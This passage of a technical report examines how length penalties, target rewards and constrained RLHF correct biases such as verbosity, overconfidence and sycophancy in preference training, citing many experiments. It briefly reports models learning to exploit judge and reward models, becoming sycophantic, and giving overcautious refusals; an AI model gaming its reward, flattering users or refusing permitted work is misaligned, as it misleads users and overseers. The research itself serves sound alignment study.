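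Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested training methods for the same side effect. They use "overcorrection" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a model rejecting correct information from the user. They added a tentative suggestion of the correct answer to 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, and measured how often the model accepted it.

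Their own method, SMART, trains a model to reason better instead of to disagree. It first explores many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more where the model is less certain. It rewards each step by how much the step reduces uncertainty about the answer. For example, going from a 50–50 split between two answers to 90–10 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, for a reward of 0.53 before rescaling. This reward alone would also encourage growing certainty in a wrong answer, so SMART adds a reward for a correct final answer. It then trains the model on the collected reasoning with reinforcement learning.

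The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column gives its accuracy when the question contained a false suggestion. Without special training or prompting, the model answered 11.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 56.7% when there was no suggestion.

| Method | Accuracy despite a false suggestion | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
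| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning on disagreement made the model somewhat better at resisting false suggestions, but the model then accepted fewer than half of the valid corrections. Llama 2 and Mistral, the other two models in the study, accepted only 35.2% and 27.4% after the same training. With SMART, the models did better on both measures, and Llama 2 and Mistral accepted 72.1% and 64.8% of valid corrections. Training a model to resist false claims therefore doesn't have to make it less open to true ones.

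Beigi and colleagues don't report how many valid corrections the original models accepted, so the step-by-step prompt is the closest available baseline. All three models are also small and old by current standards. GRPO's result is still a useful warning because it rewarded correct answers, not disagreement. If users are wrong in nearly all of the training examples, a model can earn that reward by learning to reject their suggestions. GRPO looks far better than the step-by-step prompt if we count only false suggestions, but the model it trained rejected about half of the corrections that would have made its answers right.

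## Does penalizing one trait fix the problem?

The most common way to reduce a trait is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each unit of it, such as one point for every hundred words. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, calls length penalties a primary strategy for making models reason more efficiently. A developer who finds the right amount to subtract can correct an excess this way. But the penalty keeps pushing the trait down even after it reaches its target, and it can change other traits that tend to vary with the penalized one.

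### A penalty only changes the slope

Suppose the reward rises by w for every hundred words and the developer subtracts λ per hundred words. The new reward, (w − λ)t, is still a straight line. In the running example, the reference model's answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50, the target is 200 words and w = 1. The ideal policy's mean length is now

μ + s²(w − λ)/β.

At β = 0.1, three penalty weights give very different results:

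| Penalty weight λ | Mean length | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 words | −4.25 |
| 0.4 | 300 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 | 200 | −0.25 |
| 1.2 | 100 | −1.25 |

The right weight is w − β(t* − μ)/s², which is 0.8 here. The developer must already know the target to calculate it, and the answer holds for only one β. If β falls to 0.05, a weight of 0.8 gives a mean of 250 words. Stronger optimization (a smaller β) also magnifies errors in the weight. An error of 0.1 moves the mean by 25 words at β = 0.1 and by 250 words at β = 0.01.

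One weight can't suit every prompt either. Suppose answers to two questions both start at 150 words, with the same spread and the same reward slope, but one question needs 100 words and the other needs 400. A weight of 0.8 moves both to 200 words.

Developers could also reach 200 words by raising β to 0.5, but this would weaken training on every other quality. A penalty lets them keep β low and still hold length down, which helps explain its appeal.

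A linear penalty can create a peak if the reward flattens as answers get longer. If an answer of x hundred words earns 4√x and the penalty is λx, where λ is the penalty's weight, the total is highest at 4/λ² hundred words. That is 400 words for λ = 1, 100 for λ = 2 and 25 for λ = 4, so doubling the weight the developer chose cuts the best-scoring length to a quarter.

Penalizing length can cause a similar problem when a program checks whether a model's reasoning led to the right answer. In the usual formula, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct response gets a reward of 1 − γ × (number of tokens) and a wrong one gets 0. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right with 6,000 tokens and 60% right with 2,000. At γ = 0.00001, the average reward is 0.75 for long responses and 0.59 for short ones. At γ = 0.0001, it is 0.32 for long responses and 0.48 for short ones, so training favours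 the less accurate short responses. According to the paper, simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes models perform worse.

Some methods use accuracy to decide when to ease the length penalty. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty during training and relaxes it when responses become too short. On mathematics problems, this cut length by more than half with similar accuracy, whereas a fixed penalty could make training collapse. The survey describes another method that switches the penalty off whenever accuracy drops. Developers can't easily copy these methods for warmth or tone, because no program can check whether a response has gone too far.

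A hard limit on length can also leave responses shorter than necessary. In *DLER* (2025), responses over 4,000 tokens received zero reward, but the model's responses settled at about 2,000 tokens. On many prompts, all 16 sampled responses exceeded the limit and scored the same, so those prompts gave the model nothing to learn from. Easy prompts, where short responses were consistently right, therefore dominated training. Filtering out prompts that were too easy or too hard let the model use more of the limit.

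### A length penalty that affected confidence and accuracy

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a penalty shortens a model's responses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using prompts from UltraFeedback and the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted λ points from each reward for every 100 tokens in the response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting for 600 steps on each of four random seeds, with β = 0.02.

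They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. The models also stated the probability that each of their trivia answers was right. The table shows averages over the four seeds.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
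| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and MMLU scores held steady. But at the highest weight, the model's accuracy on trivia questions was 15 percentage points lower than without a penalty, while its stated confidence rose by four points. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the lower AUC shows. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so RLHF alone doesn't explain them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model dropped a right answer, didn't change significantly.

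Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as a shift from length to overconfidence, but most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8, and only four of those 19 extra points came from higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, confidence and accuracy changed in the same directions as at λ = 8, but the changes are too small to establish with four seeds.

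The proposed explanation is that hedges take up words and reward models already favour confident answers. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 including it lowers the score by roughly 0.7 points. This is plausible, but the experiment measured a stated probability rather than hedging, and it didn't test whether confidence had a stronger effect on the trained model's reward. The explanation also doesn't show why the model would give more wrong answers.

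Miao and colleagues (2025), whose work Lamparth and colleagues discuss, trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters with PPO and a similar fixed penalty on length. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues didn't compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalized model, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

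### Why reducing one trait moves another

Two correlated traits are enough to produce a side effect. In this example, length and confidence are measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and their correlation is assumed to be −0.3 because hedged answers tend to be longer. The reward gives one point for each standard deviation of either trait, and β = 1. If the traits are normally distributed, each trait's mean shifts by its own reward slope plus the correlation times the other trait's reward slope.

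| | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for both traits | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Penalty cancels the reward for length | −0.3 | 1.0 |

Penalizing length raises confidence further, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. Without the penalty, the reward for length favoured long answers, which contain more hedges, and this kept confidence lower. Length also falls below its starting point, because the reward for confidence favours short answers. So even a penalty that exactly cancels the reward for length can make answers too short.

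In general, a penalty of λ on one trait changes the mean of another by −λ/β times their covariance in the reference model. The same formula applies to true answer quality. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.2, this penalty lowers mean quality by 0.2.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Responses that a judge model classified as endorsing the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for differences between models and posts. The models gave one-word verdicts in a separate query, but those had no reliable link to the length of the full responses.

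If this link holds during training, a length penalty would encourage endorsement, perhaps because disagreeing tactfully takes more words. The GRPO experiment found no increase in sycophancy, but it measured a different kind from endorsement. Its starting model also already gave up 65% of its right answers under pressure, which left less room for an increase.

The link can also run the other way. In a 2026 study by Beigi, Jin and colleagues that the paper cites, training a model to exploit a reward model's preference for wordy answers also made it more sycophantic. Developers therefore have to measure how traits vary together in the model they are training.

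### What counts as a successful correction?

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing models trained with and without it. They check whether true quality improved and whether any other unwanted trait they track changed. Correlations in the reference model can produce each outcome. In this example, the penalty again cancels a length reward of one point per standard deviation at β = 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

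| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

A contaminated success improves overall quality but also shifts another bias. A neutral substitution shifts another bias without changing quality. If neither quality nor the other bias changes, the correction had no detectable effect.

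In this scheme, "overcorrection" means that true quality falls and no other tracked bias moves, not that the model has too little of the trait. In the first example, a penalty of 1.2 cut answers from 400 words to 100, half the 200 that readers wanted. Quality still rose from −4.25 to −1.25, so the penalty would count as a success if no other trait changed.

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The penalty may be too large, or the trait may carry useful information that the penalty removes. To find out which, a developer can train with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the penalty. If any of these gives better results than no penalty, the full penalty was too large. If none does, the developer needs a different kind of correction.

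### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

Developers often check a corrected reward model by scoring a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can reliably separate success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The proof uses four reference models that differ only in how their traits vary together, much like the four rows of the table above. All four cases use the same reward model, penalty and test responses, so any score computed from these is also the same. But training leads to four different outcomes because it acts on the responses each model tends to write.

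Suppose long answers in the test set hedge no more often than short ones. A penalty on length will then appear to affect only length. But if the model in training hedges mostly in its long answers, the penalty will also make it hedge less. Adding prompts or traits to the test set doesn't solve this, because the set still doesn't show how the model's own responses vary.

The proof doesn't apply if the test responses come from the reference model and the developer knows β. The developer can then weight each response by e^(r/β) to estimate what training would do. This works poorly when training favours responses that the reference model rarely writes, such as the 400-word answers in the example.

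Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks all the responses as before, but training behaves as if β had doubled. In the running example without a penalty, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the mean length from 400 words to 275.

Developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring quality and the other traits in the trained models, almost by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in those traits and in quality. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality, for which developers have to rely on a stand-in such as accuracy or independent human judgments.

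Fixed tests can still serve as a rough guide. In a study by Wen and colleagues (2025) that the paper cites, a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.75 with results from best-of-N sampling and at 0.61 with those from PPO. But the best-scoring reward model isn't always the best for training. Of four reward models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the one with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy, although the four policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points.

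### What happened to published corrections?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting another:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting.
- Twelve reported better quality in the trained or selected responses but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out substitution.
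- Thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of those responses.

No study in the review measured the trained model's confidence, although this is one of the traits a length penalty seems most likely to affect. Many of the 30 corrections may still have worked.

Two of the five failures come from the researchers' own tests, in which reward models chose the best of 64 responses. One failure was Huang and colleagues' calibration method, discussed earlier. With this method, two of the five reward models chose worse responses to AlpacaEval prompts, two chose better ones and one showed no clear change. The method also lowered the AllenAI reward model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method counts as the other failure because of the AllenAI result already described.

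A linear penalty also gave mixed results in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. At β = 0.05, it lowered the win rate for summaries of Reddit posts from about 56% to 45%. The paper reports this difference as statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Differences at other values of β were within the margin of error.

Length balancing, a different correction, adjusts the training data so that reward models can't rely on length. It is the clearest case of a correction leaving answers shorter than they were before preference training. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a method that gives length a different weight for each prompt. According to the review, length balancing cut answers to 125 tokens, from 198 before preference training. GPT-4o judged these answers better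 than those from uncorrected training 25% of the time and worse 45% of the time.

With a separate weight for each prompt, answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 without a correction. GPT-4o preferred the corrected model's answers 37% of the time and rejected them 28%. This supports keeping some reward for length on prompts that need long answers, but the evidence comes from a single training run judged by one model.

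### How to check whether a correction worked

The GRPO experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and capped responses at 256 tokens during training. Larger models might react differently. The result also depends on which traits the researchers tracked. An audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that the same reward model favours made-up supporting details and triple spaces between words. A length penalty could shift training towards either, and the experiment's measurements would not show it.

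Lamparth and colleagues also compare only averages. An average can be correct because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as in the earlier example of confidence on easy and hard questions.

For a more complete check, the developer samples responses to new prompts from the starting model, the model trained without the correction and the model trained with it. Some prompts should need more of the trait and others less. For each response, the developer measures how far the trait is above or below the target for that prompt, then plots the distribution and looks at both tails.

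The penalties from the start of this section show why both tails matter. With a target of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, the results are:

| Penalty weight λ | More than 50 words too long | More than 50 words too short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 84% |

The heaviest penalty would score best on a test that counts only overlong answers. With 400 independent prompts, the standard error on a share of 16% is about two percentage points, so even a modest sample would be enough to detect the problem.

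The developer should make the same plots for traits the penalty didn't target, including confidence, agreement, refusals and formatting. For confidence, one tail contains wrong guesses stated as fact, and the other contains hedged answers to questions the model reliably gets right. For agreement, the model accepts a user's false claim in one tail and rejects a valid correction in the other. Someone should also read responses from each tail, since an automatic measure can count a useful explanation as padding. If the check passes, the developer can repeat it with a second starting model, because the same penalty can have different side effects on different models.

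## Which rewards have a target built in?

A reward has a target built in if it stops increasing once the trait reaches a stated amount. The simplest example is the peaked reward from the section on overshoot, −k(t − t*)². With this reward, the mean length approaches the target and never passes it, however small β is. To use such a reward, a developer needs a number for the target and a way to measure the trait in every response. Both are easy to get for length, so nearly all the experiments concern length, often that of a model's reasoning rather than its final answer.

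### Penalizing the distance from a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for as many tokens as the prompt requests. They added a target length L_T, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, to each mathematics problem. The reward for a response of length L was

1[correct] − α|L − L_T|, with α = 0.0003,

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a response of 2,000 tokens loses 0.3 and a response of 500 loses 0.15.

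This penalty grows by the same amount with each token away from the target. Going 100 tokens over lowers the reward by 0.03, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than three percentage points. With a squared penalty, small misses would barely lower the reward.

After 700 training steps, average lengths on mathematics problems were within about 3% of the requested length, but responses that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%, and more training cut it to 10%. On general-knowledge questions the average error was 41%, mostly because the model wrote less than requested when the requested length was large and the question didn't need it. Accuracy was about 1% lower than for the same model trained without a length target.

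Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a one-sided version, for users who want a limit rather than an exact length:

1[correct] · clip(α(L_T − L) + 0.5, 0, 1).

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α and a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct response earns 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0.2 at 2,000 and 0.65 at 500. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) restates this formula with L − L_T, which would reward the model for exceeding the target. The original has the sign shown here.

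The one-sided reward keeps rising as a response gets shorter than the limit, so it has no peak at L_T. Cutting 100 tokens from a 1,000-token response raises the reward for a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.53, so the average reward rises even if accuracy drops from 80% to 76%. In practice, the model matched the accuracy of unrestricted training, sometimes with half the tokens of the exact version. But only the check for correct answers stops the shortening. No program can check warmth or assertiveness in this way, so the same formula would push those traits towards too little.

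Larger models have been harder to train to a target. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used the exact reward with the same α on a 32-billion-parameter model, with only a few targets, such as 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, to make the task easier. The model got better at mathematics and coding, but its length penalties fell slowly, and the runs ended before it could meet its targets precisely. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Training used the exact reward for about 300 steps and then the one-sided reward for about 100.

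Liu and colleagues found the one-sided reward stable when responses could run to 4,096 tokens but erratic at 16,384. They attribute this to the wide range, which leaves the model few examples near any given target. The formula could add to the difficulty, because with a fixed α it penalizes the same percentage error more heavily when the target is longer. At α = 0.0003, missing the target by 20% lowers the reward by 0.06 when the target is 1,000 tokens and by 0.6 when it is 10,000.

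### Rewards that are flat within a range

Some rewards treat every length in a range as equally good. In *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), when an instruction sets a maximum length, the reward is zero at any permitted length and falls by one for each unit over the limit. Fujikoshi and Okadome object in *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025) that a 30-word summary and a 90-word one then satisfy "within 100 words" equally well, although the longer one is usually more useful.

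The paper compares four rewards. D is the number of words by which a summary breaks the instruction. For a summary that obeys a limit, P is its distance from that limit in words, beyond a margin of 10%. The table gives each reward for the instruction "within 100 words".

| Reward | Formula | 30 words | 95 words | 120 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if D = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plateau | −D | 0 | 0 | −20 |
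| Linear proximity | −D if D > 0, otherwise −0.5P | −30 | 0 | −20 |
| Exponential proximity | e^(−0.01D) if D > 0, otherwise e^(−0.005P) | 0.74 | 1 | 0.82 |

The two proximity rewards score the 120-word summary above the 30-word one, even though only the shorter one obeys the instruction.

Fujikoshi and Okadome used GRPO to train two models of about a billion parameters to summarize news articles. The instructions asked for an exact length, an approximate length, a maximum, a minimum or a range. The results below are for English articles, and "miss" is the average linear proximity penalty, measured in words.

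| Training reward | Llama: obeyed | Llama: miss | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 25.0 | 40% | 18.1 |
| Binary | 50% | 14.2 | 48% | 13.8 |
| Plateau | 71% | 5.3 | 57% | 10.3 |
| Linear proximity | 60% | 3.3 | 57% | 6.4 |
| Exponential proximity | 61% | 2.3 | 57% | 5.8 |

The binary reward did worst, probably because it scores a miss of two words the same as a miss of 200, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. For Llama, the plateau reward was best at getting the model to follow the length instruction, and the exponential reward was best at getting it close to the stated length. For Gemma, the exponential reward was at least as good as the plateau at both. The choice of reward depends partly on whether a user who writes "within 100 words" means a ceiling or a rough target.

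Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, built a range with two edges. They trained a model to write the reply that a particular person would give in a chat or on Reddit, and set the range around the length of that person's real reply. With r as the ratio of the two lengths, the chat penalty is

- 0.40 · (0.6 − r)/0.6 if r is below 0.6,
- zero if r is between 0.6 and 1.4,
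- 0.20 · (r − 1.4)/1.4 if r is above 1.4, up to a maximum of 0.40.

If the real reply had 50 words, a reply of 30 to 70 words gets no penalty. A reply of 15 words, half the lower limit, loses 0.20, and a reply of 105 words, 1.5 times the upper limit, loses 0.10. On Reddit the range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.1 times the length of the real reply, and the penalty weight for short replies is three times the weight for long ones. The main experiments compare different ways of judging the replies, so they don't show how much the length penalty contributed.

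A range is better than a single target when readers don't care about differences within it, or when the developer knows the best amount only roughly. If anything from 80 to 120 words would serve readers equally well, a target of exactly 100 rewards the model for padding an 85-word answer and for cutting a useful sentence from a 115-word one. With a range, only the quality of those answers affects their reward. A single target is better when the exact amount matters, as it does for text that has to fill a fixed space. Both ends of a range should be acceptable to the developer, though, because any other reward that slightly favours length will move answers to the upper end.

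### Constraining the average

Constrained RLHF sets a target for the average of a reward instead of changing the reward's shape. Moskovitz and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for a policy trained on several rewards at once, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements it. Each reward is a useful guide to quality only up to some level, called the proxy point. To find this level, the 2025 paper trains policies to maximize the reward without a KL penalty and plots their scores against a "gold" reward model's scores. In the running example, where quality peaks at 200 words, the proxy point for a reward on length is an average of 200 words.

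Training then holds each reward at its proxy point by adjusting its weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual procedure for constraints of this kind, which alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy with the current weights. The second changes each weight in proportion to the remaining gap:

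λ ← λ + η · (target level − current average),

where η is the step size. The weight rises while the average is too low and falls while it is too high.

Suppose the reward for length is λt, with t in hundreds of words and β = 0.1. The policy's mean length is then 150 + 250λ words. Starting from λ = 1 with η = 0.2, the weight and the mean change as follows:

| Update | λ | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
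| Start | 1 | 400 words |
| 1 | 0.6 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 225 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 200 |

The best fixed penalty in the previous section also left a slope of 0.2, but the developer had to calculate it. Here the updates reach that slope without the calculation, and if β is halved, they reach the new value, 0.1.

The updates can also overshoot. In this example, each update multiplies the gap between the mean and the target by 1 − 2.5η, so the mean swings between 400 words and zero at η = 0.8, and the swings grow at larger η. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the general rule that a reward's average responds to its own weight at a rate equal to the reward's variance divided by the KL coefficient, which is where the 2.5 comes from. Stronger optimization means a lower KL coefficient, so it requires smaller steps.

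The same paper tests the method on policies that choose between two candidate responses. The policy had to maximize a safety score while keeping its average helpfulness score at or above −0.647. Helpfulness started at −0.887 and ended at −0.648 on the training data, 0.001 below the target, and at −0.629 on new data. The safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The test shows that the method can bring a score close to a chosen target, but because both scores come from learned reward models, it doesn't show that the target was the right one.

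A minimum like this one doesn't limit excess, because its multiplier can't go below zero. Once the average is high enough, the reward stops pushing it up but doesn't push it back down. Pushing it down requires a negative multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues let the multiplier range from −1 to 1 by passing it through the tanh function, which flattens out near those limits. At a multiplier of 0.99, an update has only about 2% of the effect it has at zero. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that the multiplier therefore stayed high for too long after the constraint was satisfied, and clips it at −1 and 1 instead of using tanh.

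*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty weight instead of adjusting a multiplier. It argues that the usual guarantees hold only for an average of the policies produced during training, and that nobody can average a large model's parameters this way. Its method subtracts nothing while the average of the penalized quantity is below a threshold, and the fixed weight times the excess when it is above. The developer only needs to make the weight large enough. For example, if length earns one point per hundred words, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 200 words, any weight of 0.8 or more stops the mean at exactly 200 words. With an ordinary length penalty, a weight of 1.2 cut answers to 100 words.

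Since all these methods control an average, they leave the spread of lengths unchanged, just as early stopping does.

### Rewards that level off

A saturating reward rises with a trait up to a point and then stays constant. Wang and colleagues used one to reward simulated replies for seeming human. A judge model compared each simulated reply with the person's real one on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning the simulated reply seemed more likely to be the real one. The reward was (min(score, 5) − 1)/6, so any score of 5 or above earned 0.67. In early experiments without the cap, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones, which suggested it was exploiting the judge.

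Suppose the reward rises by one point per hundred words until it saturates at 200 words. At β = 0.1 the mean length is 216 words, compared with 400 if the reward keeps rising. Even with the strongest optimization, the mean can't exceed 226 words, the average length of reference answers with at least 200 words. These answers all get the same reward, so training keeps them in their original proportions.

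A saturating reward limits excess but doesn't penalize it, because a 900-word answer earns as much as a 200-word one. If the reference model already averages 300 words, nearly all of its answers earn the full reward and training leaves them long. Saturation also doesn't offset other rewards that favor length. If a second reward adds 0.2 points per hundred words, the mean reaches 650 words at β = 0.01. Correcting an existing excess requires a reward that falls once the trait exceeds its target.

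### Using length only to choose between good answers

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) introduces QGLAS, a method that controls length without a fixed target. QGLAS first computes each response's advantage from quality alone. It then averages the length of the responses with a positive advantage and gives a bonus only to those shorter than that average. It doesn't penalize long responses, and it shrinks the bonus when the responses with a positive advantage differ a lot in quality.

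Suppose four responses have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.6, so the first two have advantages of 0.3 and 0.2. The best response has 640 tokens and the second-best has 360, for an average of 500. With the paper's main settings, and assuming that a response half as long as the average earns the full bonus, the second-best response gets a bonus of 0.14. This raises its advantage to 0.34, so training favours it over the best response. If its quality score were 0.65 instead of 0.8, its final advantage would be 0.21 against 0.34 for the best response, and training would favour the best response despite its length.

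The table compares QGLAS with GR³, the multiplicative length penalty from an earlier section, at strengths that shorten responses by about a third. Scores are averages over tests of instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing, and token counts include reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
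| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept almost all the gain in the average score. Weng and colleagues attribute part of GR³'s loss to responses whose advantage changes sign when length is added to the reward, so that training discourages good responses or encourages bad ones. The sign changed 12% of the time on stored responses with graded quality scores. Li and colleagues had found no loss of quality with GR³, but they used a far smaller penalty weight and divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

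Among the good responses, adding a penalty for long ones to the reward for short ones lowered Qwen's score from 32.3 to 30.1. This suggests that some of the long responses were long for good reasons. QGLAS also didn't reverse GLM's loss in instruction following, which the average doesn't show. GLM's score for instruction following fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the quality reward alone, and was 39.0 with QGLAS.

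Without a target, the final length depends on the strength of the bonus and on the quality reward. As good responses get shorter, their average length falls, and later responses must be shorter still to earn the same bonus. The shortening stops only when the loss in quality outweighs the bonus. If the quality reward doesn't penalize missing content, answers can end up too short.

### Who sets the target?

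A developer can set one target for all prompts, use a rule to choose a target for each prompt, or let the user decide. A single target is the easiest to train, but it suits only a narrow product, such as a tool that writes headlines.

Liu and colleagues give a correct response to a reasoning problem a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a target length, which depends on the problem's difficulty. The model attempts each problem several times during training, and the share of correct attempts determines whether the problem counts as easy, medium or hard. About every 20 steps, the method updates the three targets by estimating how many correct responses would fit within different lengths. On a set of competition problems, this approach raised a small model's accuracy by 6.1 points and cut its tokens by 63%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related method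 that changes the reward according to how many responses in a group are correct.

Both rules need a program that recognizes correct answers. For chat, a developer could use the length of a good existing answer to the same prompt as the target, much as Wang and colleagues used the person's real reply. This only works in training, so the model has to learn to infer the right length from the prompt.

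Users can set a target through an instruction or a setting. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), the user adds a tag such as "[Response Length: LONG]" to the prompt. Each tag has its own length penalty during training, so the model learns to associate the tag with a length. Commercial products offer users similar controls. OpenAI's API has offered a verbosity parameter with low, medium and high levels since GPT-5, and ChatGPT has the choice of tones described earlier.

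A setting that just adds an instruction to the prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions. The untrained models in Fujikoshi and Okadome's experiment followed length instructions only 34% and 40% of the time on English articles, though larger models may do better.

A setting helps most when readers want different amounts, as in the earlier example where half want 100 words and half want 300. Anyone who never changes the setting still gets the developer's default.

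Users shouldn't set every target. An answer's ideal length and warmth are largely matters of taste, but how confident it should sound depends on the evidence. A user who asks for a direct style may want fewer words of caution, but that request doesn't make a 60% guess any more likely to be right. The section after next covers scoring rules, which tie the reward for confidence to whether the answer is right.

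### How a target can fail

A reward with a target moves a model toward that target whether or not it is the right amount, so strong optimization is safe only if the target is accurate. Suppose readers want 200 words but the developer sets the reward's peak at 300. At β = 1, the mean is 200 words and average quality is −0.17, because weak optimization moves the model only part of the way to the peak. At β = 0.1, optimization is stronger, the mean is 275 words, and average quality is −0.60, which is worse than the −0.50 before training.

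Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested badly placed targets. They trained models on mathematics problems without checking the answers, using only a reward for correct formatting and one for length. With x as the length divided by the maximum allowed and p as the position of the peak, the length reward is

- 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x is at most p,
- 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x is above p.

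With the peak at p = 0.5, a response at half the maximum length earns 1, one at a quarter earns 0.75 and one at three-quarters earns 0.5. Training with this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for training on correct answers. Peaks between 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar results, from 55.4% to 57.4%, so the target didn't have to be precise. But with the peak at 1.0, responses soon grew to the limit and were cut off. With the peak at 0.1, they kept shrinking, and accuracy rose briefly and then fell. A reward that simply increased with length also did badly, with 52.9% of responses cut off by step 54.

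A target that ignores context can be right on average and wrong for most prompts. Liu and colleagues measured the cost of a common limit for reasoning by counting every response over the limit as wrong during training:

| Limit in training | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The harder AIME problems lost more at both limits. Over 75% of responses to them exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH-500.

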